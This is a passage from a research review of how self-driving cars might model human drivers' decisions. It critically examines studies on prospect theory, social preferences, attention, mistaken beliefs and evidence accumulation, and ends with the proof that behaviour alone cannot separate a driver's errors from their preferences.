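In the cup-stacking survey, Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the participants' choices and then scored them on the same choices. For the yellow light, they describe no separate set of test answers either. Noisy rationality has one parameter, the coefficient β, and the prospect-theory model adds five more. When people choose between two options, each condition yields only one percentage, and almost any model that can go above 50% for the worse option can match it. Prospect theory's better score in the 5% case therefore mostly confirms that noisy rationality can't go above 50% for the worse option, and gives little reason to prefer prospect theory to another model that can.

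Kwon and colleagues also simulated groups of reckless drivers, who accelerated even though the light nearly always turned red. The prospect-theory model fitted them too. Because the model can fit both excessive caution and excessive recklessness, it is useful for describing drivers' behaviour, but each good fit is weaker evidence that it correctly describes how they decide.

The significance tests don't settle the matter either. Both models predict a percentage for the whole group, so the tests can't be comparing individual people. They appear to compare 30 sets of parameters drawn by the fitting algorithm, which would explain why the test for the cup-stacking survey has 29 degrees of freedom although 50 people took part. The very small p-values would then mean that the algorithm reliably found a better fit to these answers. They wouldn't show whether 30 other drivers would answer the same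 way.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce, but reply that both models learned from the same amount of data. That makes the comparison fair in one respect, but a more flexible model still has an advantage if it isn't tested on new choices. They also acknowledge that the robot must already know the rewards and probabilities the person faces, and that the main experiments involve only a single decision.

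In a better test, reported in an appendix, seventeen people played two maze games. In each game, they had a 95% chance of being in one version of the maze and a 5% chance of being in another with different rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the other. Prospect theory predicted the new moves better (p < 0.05).

The choices in the mazes are also stronger evidence of distorted probabilities. Twelve of the 17 players chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose about 0.9 points for certain over 1.6 points with a 5% chance of losing 10, although the risky route was worth more on average. At least ten players must have made both choices. A player who was simply risk-averse would refuse the first gamble, and one who simply enjoyed risk would accept the second. Giving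 too much weight to a 5% chance explains both choices, and the standard parameters predict both. However, the players had only two minutes per game, so some may have misjudged the routes for other reasons.

The cup-stacking robot provides some evidence that a better prediction is useful even if its explanation is wrong. Ten people built towers with a real robot arm and chose the stable tower in 75% of the recorded trials. When the robot used noisy rationality, it predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the person and robot finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. But a robot programmed to predict the stable tower for any reason would have had the same advantage.

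### Prospect theory at a real roundabout

In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) fitted prospect theory to recorded driving. For 67 encounters at a roundabout entrance with no stop sign, they predicted whether the entering driver would go ahead of a car already in the roundabout or wait for it. Going ahead is a gamble because the entering driver has to brake if the other car doesn't yield.

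Their method tries to separate goals from distortions by learning them from different data. They first applied inverse reinforcement learning to driving that involved no such decision, which gave them weights for speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and safety. They then fixed those weights and looked for the distortions that best explained the decisions at the entrance. The separation depends on their assumption that drivers want the same things in both settings. A driver embarrassed about holding up the queue, for example, has a goal at the entrance that doesn't show on an open road.

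The fitted α was 0.98, so drivers barely distorted the outcomes, but the fitted γ was 0.67, which made a 5% chance count as about 12%. The model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a simple rule based on which car would arrive first. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, or 63 and 54 out of 66, so the difference may come from only a few encounters.

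A neural network scored 97% when Sun and colleagues shuffled one-second clips at random, which put clips from the same encounter into both the training and test data. Its score fell to 65% when they kept each encounter whole. They do not describe such a split for the prospect-theory model, although it has so few parameters that it is much less likely to memorise individual encounters.

The most useful comparison is missing. Setting α and γ to 1 would reduce the model to noisy rationality with the same learned goals, and the difference in accuracy would measure how much the distortions contribute. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the improvement over the simple rule comes entirely from the learned goals.

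The estimate of γ also depends on probabilities that nobody observed. Sun and colleagues used the two cars' arrival times to calculate the chance that the other car would yield. Their formula gives 50% if both cars would arrive together and 88% if the entering car would arrive two seconds earlier. If cars at this roundabout actually yield less readily than the formula implies, a driver with an accurate sense of local habits would seem to underestimate a large probability, and the formula's error would appear in the fit as a distortion in the driver.

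### Adding other people's outcomes to the reward function

Some researchers leave the driver's reasoning intact and enlarge the reward function. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, add concern for other people, using a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle φ that sets how much someone weighs another person's reward against their own:

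total reward = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

An egoistic driver has an angle of about 0° and ignores the other person's reward. A prosocial driver, at about 45°, gives both rewards equal weight, and an altruistic one, at about 90°, considers only the other person's. A competitive driver, at about −45°, gains from the other's loss. If letting someone merge lowers a driver's reward by 1 unit and raises the merging driver's by 2, the driver should make room if their angle is above about 27°. A car whose model treats every driver as egoistic would misclassify this courtesy as an error.

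To estimate a driver's angle, the car predicts how the driver would move at different angles and compares each prediction with what the driver does. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 highway merges from NGSIM, a public collection of American traffic recordings. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the squared prediction error by 5%. Adding the best fixed angle for each driver reduced it by 18%, and continually updating the angle reduced it by 25%.

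The 25% reduction therefore includes the benefit of treating drivers as responsive at all. Compared with the egoistic game, the updated angle reduced the error by about 20%. These are squared errors, so a 25% reduction means that the typical distance between predicted and actual positions shrank by about 13%. This is still a clear improvement in predicting real traffic, and the predictions with an updated angle use only what the driver has done so far.

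It is less clear whether the angle measures a preference. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, a driver in the main lane seems egoistic after two seconds and leaves no gap. Three seconds later, the driver drops back and seems more prosocial, and once the other car has merged, the driver closes the gap and seems egoistic again. People rarely change how much they care about strangers that quickly. The driver may have noticed the merging car late, or waited to see what it would do. The angle would then have changed because the driver reacted late, not because the driver's preferences changed. A fixed angle fits the idea of a stable preference better, but it loses more than a quarter of the improvement. *SocialTraj*, the forecasting system that also infers this angle, assumes only that social preferences stay consistent over limited periods.

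Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (p < 0.002). Everyone who drives on a highway does both, so the difference probably comes from the situation rather than the person. A merging driver is running out of lane and may have to push in. If the reward function underestimates the cost of reaching the end of the lane, that urgency will look like a wish to beat the other driver.

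The angle is also hard to measure outside an encounter. In a simulated merge where Schwarting and colleagues knew the true angle, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were affecting each other, and it drifted from the true value afterwards. According to *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023), the field still lacked a measure of social preference that worked across driving scenarios. Observing that a driver made room once may therefore help little in predicting what the driver will do at the next junction.

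### Keeping away from unpredictable neighbours

Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, suspected that drivers changing lanes keep further away from cars that behave erratically. To measure how erratic each neighbouring car was, they ran an existing program to predict its motion and recorded the prediction error over the previous 0.2 seconds. The larger the error, the more heavily their reward function penalises a short time to collision with that car.

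They trained one reward function with this feature and one without it, then tested both on separate lane changes from American and German highways. The version with the feature came closer to the human trajectories on all seven test sets, by 1% to 14%, with a weighted average of 5.86%. The gains ranged from 5 to 85 centimetres, against average errors of roughly 3 to 6 metres.

Samavi and colleagues concede that almost any extra feature might have improved the fit if it wasn't closely related to the existing ones. A simple check with a meaningless feature would show how much of the 5.86% improvement comes from flexibility alone. The researchers also found few erratic drivers in their data, so most of the test provides little evidence about how people respond to such drivers. In one recorded lane change, the car ahead unexpectedly sped up and pulled away. With the enlarged reward function,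 the simulated driver kept a cautious distance, but the human driver closed the gap.

Even if the effect is real, it need not reflect a new goal. A driver who only wants to avoid a collision should leave more room beside a car whose next move is hard to guess, out of uncertainty rather than a dislike of erratic people. But Samavi and colleagues' planning problem includes no uncertainty about what neighbouring drivers will do, so the driver's uncertainty can only appear in the reward function, where it looks like a preference.

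### Predictions for new situations

The rival explanations are most useful to a self-driving car when they predict different behaviour. Suppose a driver stops at a yellow light while a self-driving car is waiting to turn left. The driver may have overweighted a small risk of a red light. Or the driver may have stopped to let the waiting car turn, or to avoid accelerating hard with a child asleep in the back seat.

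A countdown display that guarantees enough time to get through removes the risk, so the driver who overweights small risks will go, while the considerate driver and the parent will still stop. If no car is waiting to turn, only the considerate driver loses the reason to stop, and if the child is at school, only the parent does. A few well-chosen changes like these can distinguish the drivers, although a single recorded stop can't. Rahmani and colleagues call the ability to predict behaviour under such changes "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the requirements of traffic simulation that earlier surveys don't address.

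Varying the probability of danger should also help tell the two explanations apart. Someone who feels strongly about running red lights will be more cautious than the car expects at every level of risk. Prospect theory predicts too much caution about rare dangers and too little about likely ones, where people would treat a 95% chance as 85%. The yellow-light experiment couldn't reveal this lack of caution about likely dangers, since most participants stopped at 95% anyway. A test would need a likely danger with a penalty mild enough to make the choice close.

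Prospect theory also includes the bolder claim that γ describes how a driver handles probabilities in general. If so, the value learned at a roundabout should help predict how the same driver chooses between a reliable road and one that is occasionally blocked. There is reason to doubt this, because the judgement errors that Svenson and his colleagues measured were mostly uncorrelated across people. An enlarged reward function can be tested in the same way, since a driver's concern for others should carry over from a merge to a left turn.

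Tung and colleagues compared two learning algorithms in a simulation where they knew how people made their choices. The simulated people stated which of two actions they preferred from a robot moving through a crowd, where collisions were rare but serious. The first algorithm assumed that people weigh probabilities correctly, and the second allowed for prospect theory. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, the second algorithm achieved lower regret, and the first did worse even with more data. Tung and colleagues suggest that the first algorithm wrongly attributed people's attitude to risk to their goals. When the simulated people weighed probabilities correctly, the first algorithm did better because it had fewer parameters to learn.

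Neither driver model is therefore a safe default. We also can't infer from the result which model fits real drivers, because Tung and colleagues used no human participants and leave that test to future work.

Recent traffic recordings are large enough for a more direct test, but researchers have so far used them for other purposes. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined 11,879 encounters from six datasets of real driving to see when each car changed its speed. Depending on the place and type of encounter, both cars changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 34% to 59% of cases, and one clearly changed before the other in 34% to 55%. A single game in which drivers choose simultaneously and respond to each other, as Schwarting's approach assumes, therefore doesn't describe all traffic.

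Li and colleagues warn that a car that slows down after another isn't necessarily responding to it. An algorithm based on the assumption that it is may mistake a mere change of speed for courtesy. They also state that the timing of these changes can't establish what drivers want or how they decide. To compare the rival explanations, researchers would have to fit distorted risk and an enlarged reward function to the same encounters, with a similar number of free parameters, and test both on drivers and roads not used to fit either model.

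## Perception, attention and false beliefs in driver models

A driver who turns left into the path of a motorcycle may weigh risks correctly and care about the rider's safety, but not have seen the motorcycle. An observer who assumes the driver saw everything would see the turn as indifference to the rider. Some researchers therefore model drivers as choosing sensibly based on an incomplete or mistaken picture of the road. Such a model can attribute the turn to a fault in the decision procedure without changing the reward function.

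### Planning with only part of the scene

In October 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proposed attention-aware inverse planning, a method that estimates from people's driving what they tend to notice or overlook. It builds on a psychological theory by Mark Ho and others that people save effort by planning with a simplified version of the situation. Suppose a driver wants to pass a slower car while a second car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Ignoring the second car could lead to a crash, but ignoring the parked car would make the plan no worse. A driver with limited attention should therefore keep the first two cars in mind and leave out the third.

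The model turns this into a probability for each set of objects C that the driver might represent at the start of a trip:

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − n(C) + B(C))

To find V(C), the algorithm works out the best plan for a road that contains only the objects in C, then calculates the reward that plan would earn on the real road. n(C) is the number of objects in C, so each object adds one unit of mental effort. B(C) is the driver's bias, which adds a weight for each object in C, depending on its kind. The weight is positive for things the driver tends to notice and negative for things the driver tends to overlook. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may have a positive weight for ice, and someone from southern California a negative one.

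In the passing example, leaving out the parked car saves one unit and changes nothing else, so an unbiased driver includes it only 27% of the time. The formula also assumes that attention already reflects what would happen if the driver overlooked each object. A driver could have learned this from experience on a familiar road, but that is harder to believe on a new one.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the bias on a small grid with two patches of ice. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but the car slides sideways on it with a probability of 0.4. The example compares three drivers who all have this reward function. A driver who takes in the whole scene steers around both patches. A driver with a weight of −10 for ice drives over the first patch and avoids the second,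 and a driver with a weight of −100 drives over both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

By a rough calculation, ignoring the ice loses the driver about 4 points on average (0.4 × 10) where a slide can only end in a cone. Where it can end in a parked car, the average loss is up to 80, because the driver loses 100 points in a crash and also misses the 100 for reaching the goal. Noticing a patch takes 1 point of effort, and the bias adds the equivalent of another 10 or 100, depending on its weight. A weight of −10 is therefore enough to keep the driver from noticing the first kind of patch but not the second, while a weight of −100 is enough for both.

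To infer the bias, the algorithm works backwards from the recorded driving. It starts with a trial set of weights. For each set of objects the driver could have had in mind, it multiplies the probability that the driver would pick those objects by the probability that someone who saw only them would drive as recorded. The sum of these products is the probability of the recorded driving under the trial weights. The algorithm then searches for the weights that maximize this probability, a method called maximum likelihood.

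### Tests on simulated drivers

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in the grid world. They gave each driver random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 trips across 25 road layouts. The algorithm recovered the weights for ice and cones well but did worst on parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver with a weight of −50 notices one in the way, as does a driver with a weight of −10. The two drive alike, so the algorithm can't use their recorded trips to distinguish them.

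Being unable to tell two drivers apart does little harm to prediction, since they will do the same thing. But the model assumes that drivers' attention closely follows the stakes, which makes dangerous oversights rare. Simulated drivers can't show whether human attention on the road follows the stakes as closely.

In the second test, the researchers checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same behaviour with an unusual reward function. They recorded 100 trips by one simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave the algorithm the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. It could also adjust the rationality coefficient, the rate of random actions and the discounting of later rewards. Even the best fit was noisier than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver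 drove over two ice patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted one used the first and largely avoided the second.

A likely reason is that a driver who earns a bonus for ice will seek it out and still plan for the slide, while one who hasn't noticed the ice treats it like any other square. However, the researchers looked for a scenario in which inverse reinforcement learning would fail, and the winning method was the one that had generated the data. They also allowed only a simple bonus. A reward function with a separate value for every action in every square could have matched the driver's behavior much more closely, although it wouldn't predict behavior on a new road.

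For the third test, Banerjee and colleagues picked ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, in which a car had to yield, merge or change lanes. They simulated 215 drivers, each of whom attended to only one other vehicle per trip. A neural network that had learned to drive in the simulator received the scene with all other vehicles but that one erased. When the remaining vehicle was the one the driver had to pass, the network drove almost as well as with a full view. When it was an irrelevant vehicle behind the driver, the network headed straight for its destination and crashed.

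The biases in this test concerned where another vehicle was, which way it was heading and whether it was approaching. The algorithm needed about 80 nine-second trajectories, or 12 minutes of driving, to recover them reliably. A car might collect that much data on its owner, though ordinary driving contains fewer close encounters than these hand-picked scenes, but it will never have that much on a stranger at a junction. Every simulated driver mentally represented one vehicle, so mental effort did not vary and the test left out the trade-off between detail and effort.

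All the drivers in the three tests were synthetic. The Waymo recordings supplied the roads and the movements of other vehicles, which followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated driver did. Rahmani and colleagues count such replay among the simplifications that keep simulators from representing real interaction. The same model generated and analysed the driving, so the good results mean that the method works if people pay attention as the model assumes. The tests did not check whether they do, and Banerjee and colleagues name validation on human behaviour as an important next step.

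They also gave the algorithm the true reward function. Without that function, crossing the ice could mean that the driver overlooked it, or that the driver saw it and didn't mind the risk of a slide. The researchers leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work. The drivers in their model also keep the same picture of the road for a whole trip, while a real driver may start looking for ice after the first skid.

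### Mistaken beliefs about how a vehicle responds

A driver can see every object and still be wrong about what the vehicle will do. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 14 metres. On ice, it may brake at only 1.5 m/s² and need 64 metres. A driver who doesn't know the road is icy may start braking 25 metres before a stop line and slide across it. An observer who assumes the driver knew about the ice will conclude that the driver didn't care much about stopping.

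Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such beliefs. They assume that people are noisily rational in the world as they believe it to be, so the value of an action depends on its believed consequences:

Q(a) = Σ P_believed(s′ | a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the situations s′ that the person thinks could follow, R(s′) is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of continuing from there, and γ discounts future rewards. The algorithm first observes people doing tasks whose reward function the researchers know, and finds the beliefs that best explain their actions. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the same people want in new tasks.

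A single training task isn't enough, because if someone always heads for the same target, the algorithm can explain every action by assuming that the person expects that action to lead straight there. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain movements in different directions. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the person's possible beliefs to outcomes that some available action could really produce. This helped when a simulated person was confused in the same way everywhere, but had mixed results when the confusion varied from place to place.

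In one simulation, a person moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the person understood the controls, failed to learn the reward function. It succeeded when given the beliefs estimated in the first stage. An algorithm that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect its difficulty to the proof by Armstrong and Mindermann. Their first stage can in principle also run without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

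Another simulated person had a misconception closer to driving. The arrow keys controlled acceleration, but this person thought they controlled speed and that objects stop when nobody pushes them. The person kept overshooting the target and swinging back, and the algorithm correctly inferred both mistaken beliefs from this behaviour.

The human evidence comes from Lunar Lander, a computer game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds without help and 45 with help, in varying order. Without help, they crashed often, and their play would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. This suggests they believed the game was slower than it was. The assistance system used this inferred belief to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there. With help, players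 landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

These results show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone who knows how fast the game runs but can't react in time will also play as if it were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true physics and plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The assisted craft also moved 30% more slowly on average, which might have helped any player. A comparison with a system that only slowed the craft down would show how much the inferred beliefs contributed.

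The kind of help a car should give depends on which explanation is correct. A warning about the ice is enough for a driver who didn't know about it, but a driver who knows and reacts too slowly needs the car to brake.

Drivers can also be wrong about what other road users want. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models one human driver among automated cars that communicate with each other. The driver plans around a possibly mistaken idea of the other cars' goals, and the cars estimate the weights in the driver's reward function from the driver's movements. In simulated lane changes, the cars could estimate these weights even from noisy observations. But Chen and colleagues assumed that the driver's target position and speed were already known, and at a real junction the car often has to infer these.

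### Preferences, false beliefs and temptation together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to infer people's preferences while allowing for false beliefs and for actions that people had planned not to take. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by time t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. If k = 1 per day, a person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only $55 today. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), but will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

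Evans and colleagues consider two people who prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes the doughnut shop and she gives in. She is "naive" because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, who is "sophisticated", foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can explain Alice's walk only as a large random error, since someone who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to a closer branch of the shop.

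The algorithm calculates how probable many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, discounting and rationality coefficient are, given the observed walks. In one test, the data were three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by Beth's longer route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

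A similar problem could arise in a car. Suppose a driver speeds on two trips, then turns on the speed limiter before setting off on the third. The two speeding trips suggest that the driver likes speeding. Turning on the limiter suggests that they would rather not speed and don't trust themselves not to, although they may just have heard about a speed camera on that road.

The researchers compared the algorithm's answers with human judgement. When 50 people saw the three trips, 54% thought that the person preferred the café. This is close to the algorithm's 0.59, but in a sample this small it is also indistinguishable from an even split. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had twice gone straight to the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the next walk. When 71 others saw a walk without this background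 and explained it in their own words, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.

Ordinary observers also find a single walk ambiguous, and they change their explanation when they learn more about the person. But the walkers were fictional, so the experiments could only show that the algorithm's inferences somewhat resemble people's. Evans and colleagues accept this limit and call for a better standard than human judgement. The 0.59 also depends on the algorithm's prior probability of random behaviour, and rises when that prior is lower.

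### How a driver decides whether to turn

The models so far assume that the driver's beliefs about the road stay fixed while the driver chooses. In traffic, those beliefs become more accurate as the driver watches, but the gap the driver could enter shrinks in the meantime. Evidence-accumulation models describe this process by having the driver gather noisy evidence for going or waiting and act when there is enough of it.

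Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested such a model on 16 people in a driving simulator, who each made up to 120 left turns. When the driver stopped at the line, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away and approached at a constant speed, arriving 4, 5 or 6 seconds later. Drivers went ahead of the car in 47% of the 1,878 turns analysed.

In the model, the evidence x starts at zero and changes according to

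dx = g(τ + md − c) dt + dW

Here τ is the time until the oncoming car arrives, d is its distance, and dW is random noise. The weight m sets how much distance counts compared with time, c is the threshold score above which the evidence drifts towards going, and g sets how strongly the driver responds to the gap. With invented values of m = 0.02 seconds per metre and c = 7 seconds, a car 5 seconds and 120 metres away scores 7.4, so the evidence drifts towards going. If the car is 5 seconds and 90 metres away, the score is 6.8 and the evidence drifts towards waiting.

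The driver goes when x reaches an upper boundary and waits when it reaches a lower one. Both boundaries move closer to zero as the car approaches, because the driver has less time to decide. This helps to explain why drivers who went took longer to start when the car was more seconds away. A larger gap is stronger evidence for going, which on its own should speed up the decision, but it also gives the driver time to decide more carefully.

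Drivers went more often when the car was further away, even if it would arrive just as soon. A car that covers a longer distance in the same time is travelling faster and would cause a worse crash, so a concern for safety should have made drivers go less often. A misjudged arrival time explains the choice better. Some drivers may also have expected the fastest cars, which were doing 135 km/h in a city, to slow down, but they had 120 turns in which to learn that these cars never did.

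The threshold c is harder to interpret. A driver with a high c may want a wide safety margin or may think that cars arrive sooner than they do. The model has no reward function that could separate these two explanations, so it can predict that a driver will be cautious but can't explain why.

Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the model's eight parameters to each driver separately. It reproduced the response times of all 16 drivers and the choices of most, though it fitted one driver poorly. It also predicted behaviour in combinations of time and distance left out of the fitting. These response times could help an oncoming self-driving car. Almost every driver who went ahead pressed the accelerator within two seconds, so one who is still stationary after that will probably wait. On a real road, though, the car can't easily detect when the other driver started to consider the gap.

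Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. In the left-turn experiment, only a model with shrinking boundaries matched the response times. A later study of left turns, in which the oncoming car sped up or slowed down, found no benefit from shrinking boundaries. It also rejected a version of the model in which drivers used the oncoming car's acceleration as evidence, which fits the laboratory finding that people are poor at judging when accelerating objects will arrive.

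The parameters can also compensate for one another, so a good fit doesn't establish that a driver was hasty rather than, for example, insensitive to the gap. Additional measurements can help. Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *How Sure is the Driver?*, asked drivers how confident they were in their left-turn decisions. Choices and response times couldn't show whether drivers kept a single running total of evidence or two competing totals, one for going and one for waiting. According to the review, the confidence ratings favoured a single total that keeps changing after the decision.

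Attention is all-or-nothing in attention-aware inverse planning, but some studies in the review model it as a matter of degree. A model of real crashes and near-crashes fit better when it gave the growing image of the car ahead less weight, but not zero, while the driver was looking away from the road. Another study found that mental load makes pedestrians respond more weakly to evidence about an approaching car, and brain recordings supported this explanation.

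Bontje and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours accumulation as an account of when people act, but that accumulation models don't consistently predict better than other kinds. Of the 28 publications they reviewed, 14 fitted one set of parameters to everyone's data together, which may not describe any individual driver, and only ten tested a model on new data or withheld conditions. The literature is also less independent than its size suggests, since 23 of the publications share an author with the review. Companies already use these models. Waymo, for example, compares its automated driving with an accumulation-based model of how people avoid collisions.

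### What each model must be told in advance

| Model | What the researchers supply | What the model infers | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | The reward function and the kinds of attention bias to consider | The strength of each bias | None |
| Reddy and colleagues | The reward function for the training tasks, the true physics and the form that beliefs can take | Beliefs about the physics, then goals in new tasks | 12 players of a computer game |
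| Chen and colleagues | The position and speed the driver is aiming for | The weights in the driver's reward function | None |
| Evans and colleagues | The possible preferences, beliefs and types of discounting, and how likely each is at the outset | All of these together | Observers' judgements of fictional walkers |
| Zgonnikov and colleagues | The two options, the cues that count as evidence and the shape of the boundaries | Each driver's sensitivity, thresholds and delays | 16 drivers in a simulator |

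The two-stage method of Reddy and colleagues is the easiest to imagine in a car that serves its owner. When the owner reverses into a marked parking bay, the goal is fairly clear, so the car could learn from repeated attempts how the owner expects it to respond. It would still have to assume that the owner isn't also hurrying because another driver is waiting. The car has no such training tasks for an oncoming driver it has never encountered.

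The joint method of Evans and colleagues doesn't need a known reward function, but its answer depends more on the starting probabilities. In the three-trip example, those probabilities helped determine whether the café or the doughnut shop counted as the person's real preference. Zgonnikov and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving goals out of their model. The model can still predict whether a driver will take a five-second gap, but an automated car driving for that person would have to decide whether to copy the driver's threshold or correct it.

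## Why behaviour alone cannot separate error from preference

Suppose a driver approaches a yellow light that has a 5% chance of turning red before the car gets through. Suppose also that running a red light brings a $500 ticket, and that stopping will make the driver late, which will definitely cost $30. Accelerating costs $25 on average, so someone who cares only about money and weighs the risk correctly will accelerate, but this driver stops.

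The driver may overweight small risks. With the standard parameters of cumulative prospect theory, a 5% chance of a loss counts as about 11%, so going seems to cost $56. Or the driver may dislike running red lights as much as losing $300, so going costs 5% of $800, or $40. Or the driver may believe that the light turns red twice as often as it does, so going seems to cost $50. All three amounts exceed $30, so the driver would stop in each case, but stopping is the right choice only if the reason is the dislike of running red lights.

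### Testing a short list of explanations

The accounts predict different behaviour when the situation changes. For each account, the table shows how bad going seems to the driver and what the driver then does.

| Chance of red, ticket, cost of stopping | Overweights small risks | Dislikes running red lights | Believes the risk is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, $500, $30 | $56, stops | $40, stops | $50, stops |
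| 20%, $500, $150 | $129, goes | $160, stops | $200, stops |
| 20%, no ticket, $30 | $0, goes | $60, stops | $0, goes |

Raising the chance to 20% and the cost of stopping to $150 singles out the driver who overweights small risks, because that driver treats a 20% chance as only 26%. Removing the ticket then separates dislike from false belief. An observer would have to watch a noisy driver face each light several times, especially where going and stopping seem to cost nearly the same, but could still find the right explanation.

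This works because the list is short and each driver keeps the same quirk from one light to the next. But it can't distinguish the driver who dislikes running red lights from one who wrongly believes that doing so raises their insurance premium by $300. Both act the same way whatever the chance of red, the size of the ticket and the loss from stopping, so their behaviour doesn't show whether the cause is a preference or an error. Showing both drivers the insurance contract might separate them, but if the mistaken driver doesn't trust the contract, the observer needs another test.

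### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without restrictions on the list, no amount of testing is enough. They imagine an observer with perfect data, who knows how the road works and what the driver would do in every possible situation. The observer's task is to find the right decomposition, which is a pair of decision procedure and reward function that together produce the observed policy. If D is the decision procedure, R the reward function and π the policy, a decomposition has to satisfy

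D(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a procedure D such that D(R) = π. The proof is to let D be the procedure that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

For the driver who overweights small risks, this D is a fixed rule to stop at the light in the table's top row and go at the other two. Someone who follows this rule regardless of their goals will drive the same way whether they want to save money, collect tickets or look at yellow lights. Further tests can't help, because the complete policy already includes the result of every test. The reward function is therefore not identifiable from behaviour, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

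An observer who instead fixes the decision procedure can find a matching reward function for any policy the procedure can produce. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a fully rational procedure can produce every policy, since any driver is perfectly rational if their goal is to do exactly what they do. An engineer who assumes rationality and allows any reward function will therefore always get a perfect fit, so the fit is not evidence that the driver is rational.

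This ambiguity is much worse than the one that remains when the observer knows the decision procedure. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the driver is noisily rational and the dynamics and discounting are known, behaviour determines the reward function up to a "potential" that depends only on the situation. For example, a bonus for entering a street doesn't change behaviour if the driver loses an equivalent amount on leaving it. Observing the same rational driver in environments that work differently can remove the ambiguity about the potential, but not the ambiguity between error and preference.

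Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns drivers who always do the same thing in the same situation. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for people who choose with some probability between pairs of options. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

log-odds = attention × difference in reward + default

The default is a pull towards one option regardless of its merits. Suppose a car's owner chooses route A over route B 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The owner may value route A 1 unit more than route B and have no default. Or they may value route B 1 unit more but have a default of 2 towards route A because the navigation screen lists it first. With attention set to 1, both accounts predict 73%, so watching more trips won't favour either, though a statistical prior can. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) extends the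 problem to people who learn from the results of their choices, where for every biased person there is a world in which an unbiased person would act identically.

### Explanations that fit and make no sense

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" decompositions that fit any policy, and a fourth that reverses a sensible decomposition. The table applies them to the driver who overweights small risks. Its last column shows how a car would probably behave if it served the goals each decomposition assigns to the driver.

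| How the driver supposedly chooses | What the driver supposedly wants | What the car would do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule, whatever the goal | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for whatever the driver actually does, 0 for anything else | Copy the driver, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for whatever the driver actually does, 0 for anything else | Avoid doing what the driver does |
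| Overweights small risks while trying to do as badly as possible | To lose time and money | Look for tickets and delays |

The reversed decomposition works by double negation. For any decision procedure D, define −D as the procedure that does with R what D would do with −R. Then

(−D)(−R) = D(R) = π

A person who tries to save money behaves the same way as a person who wants to lose money but always does the opposite of what would achieve that.

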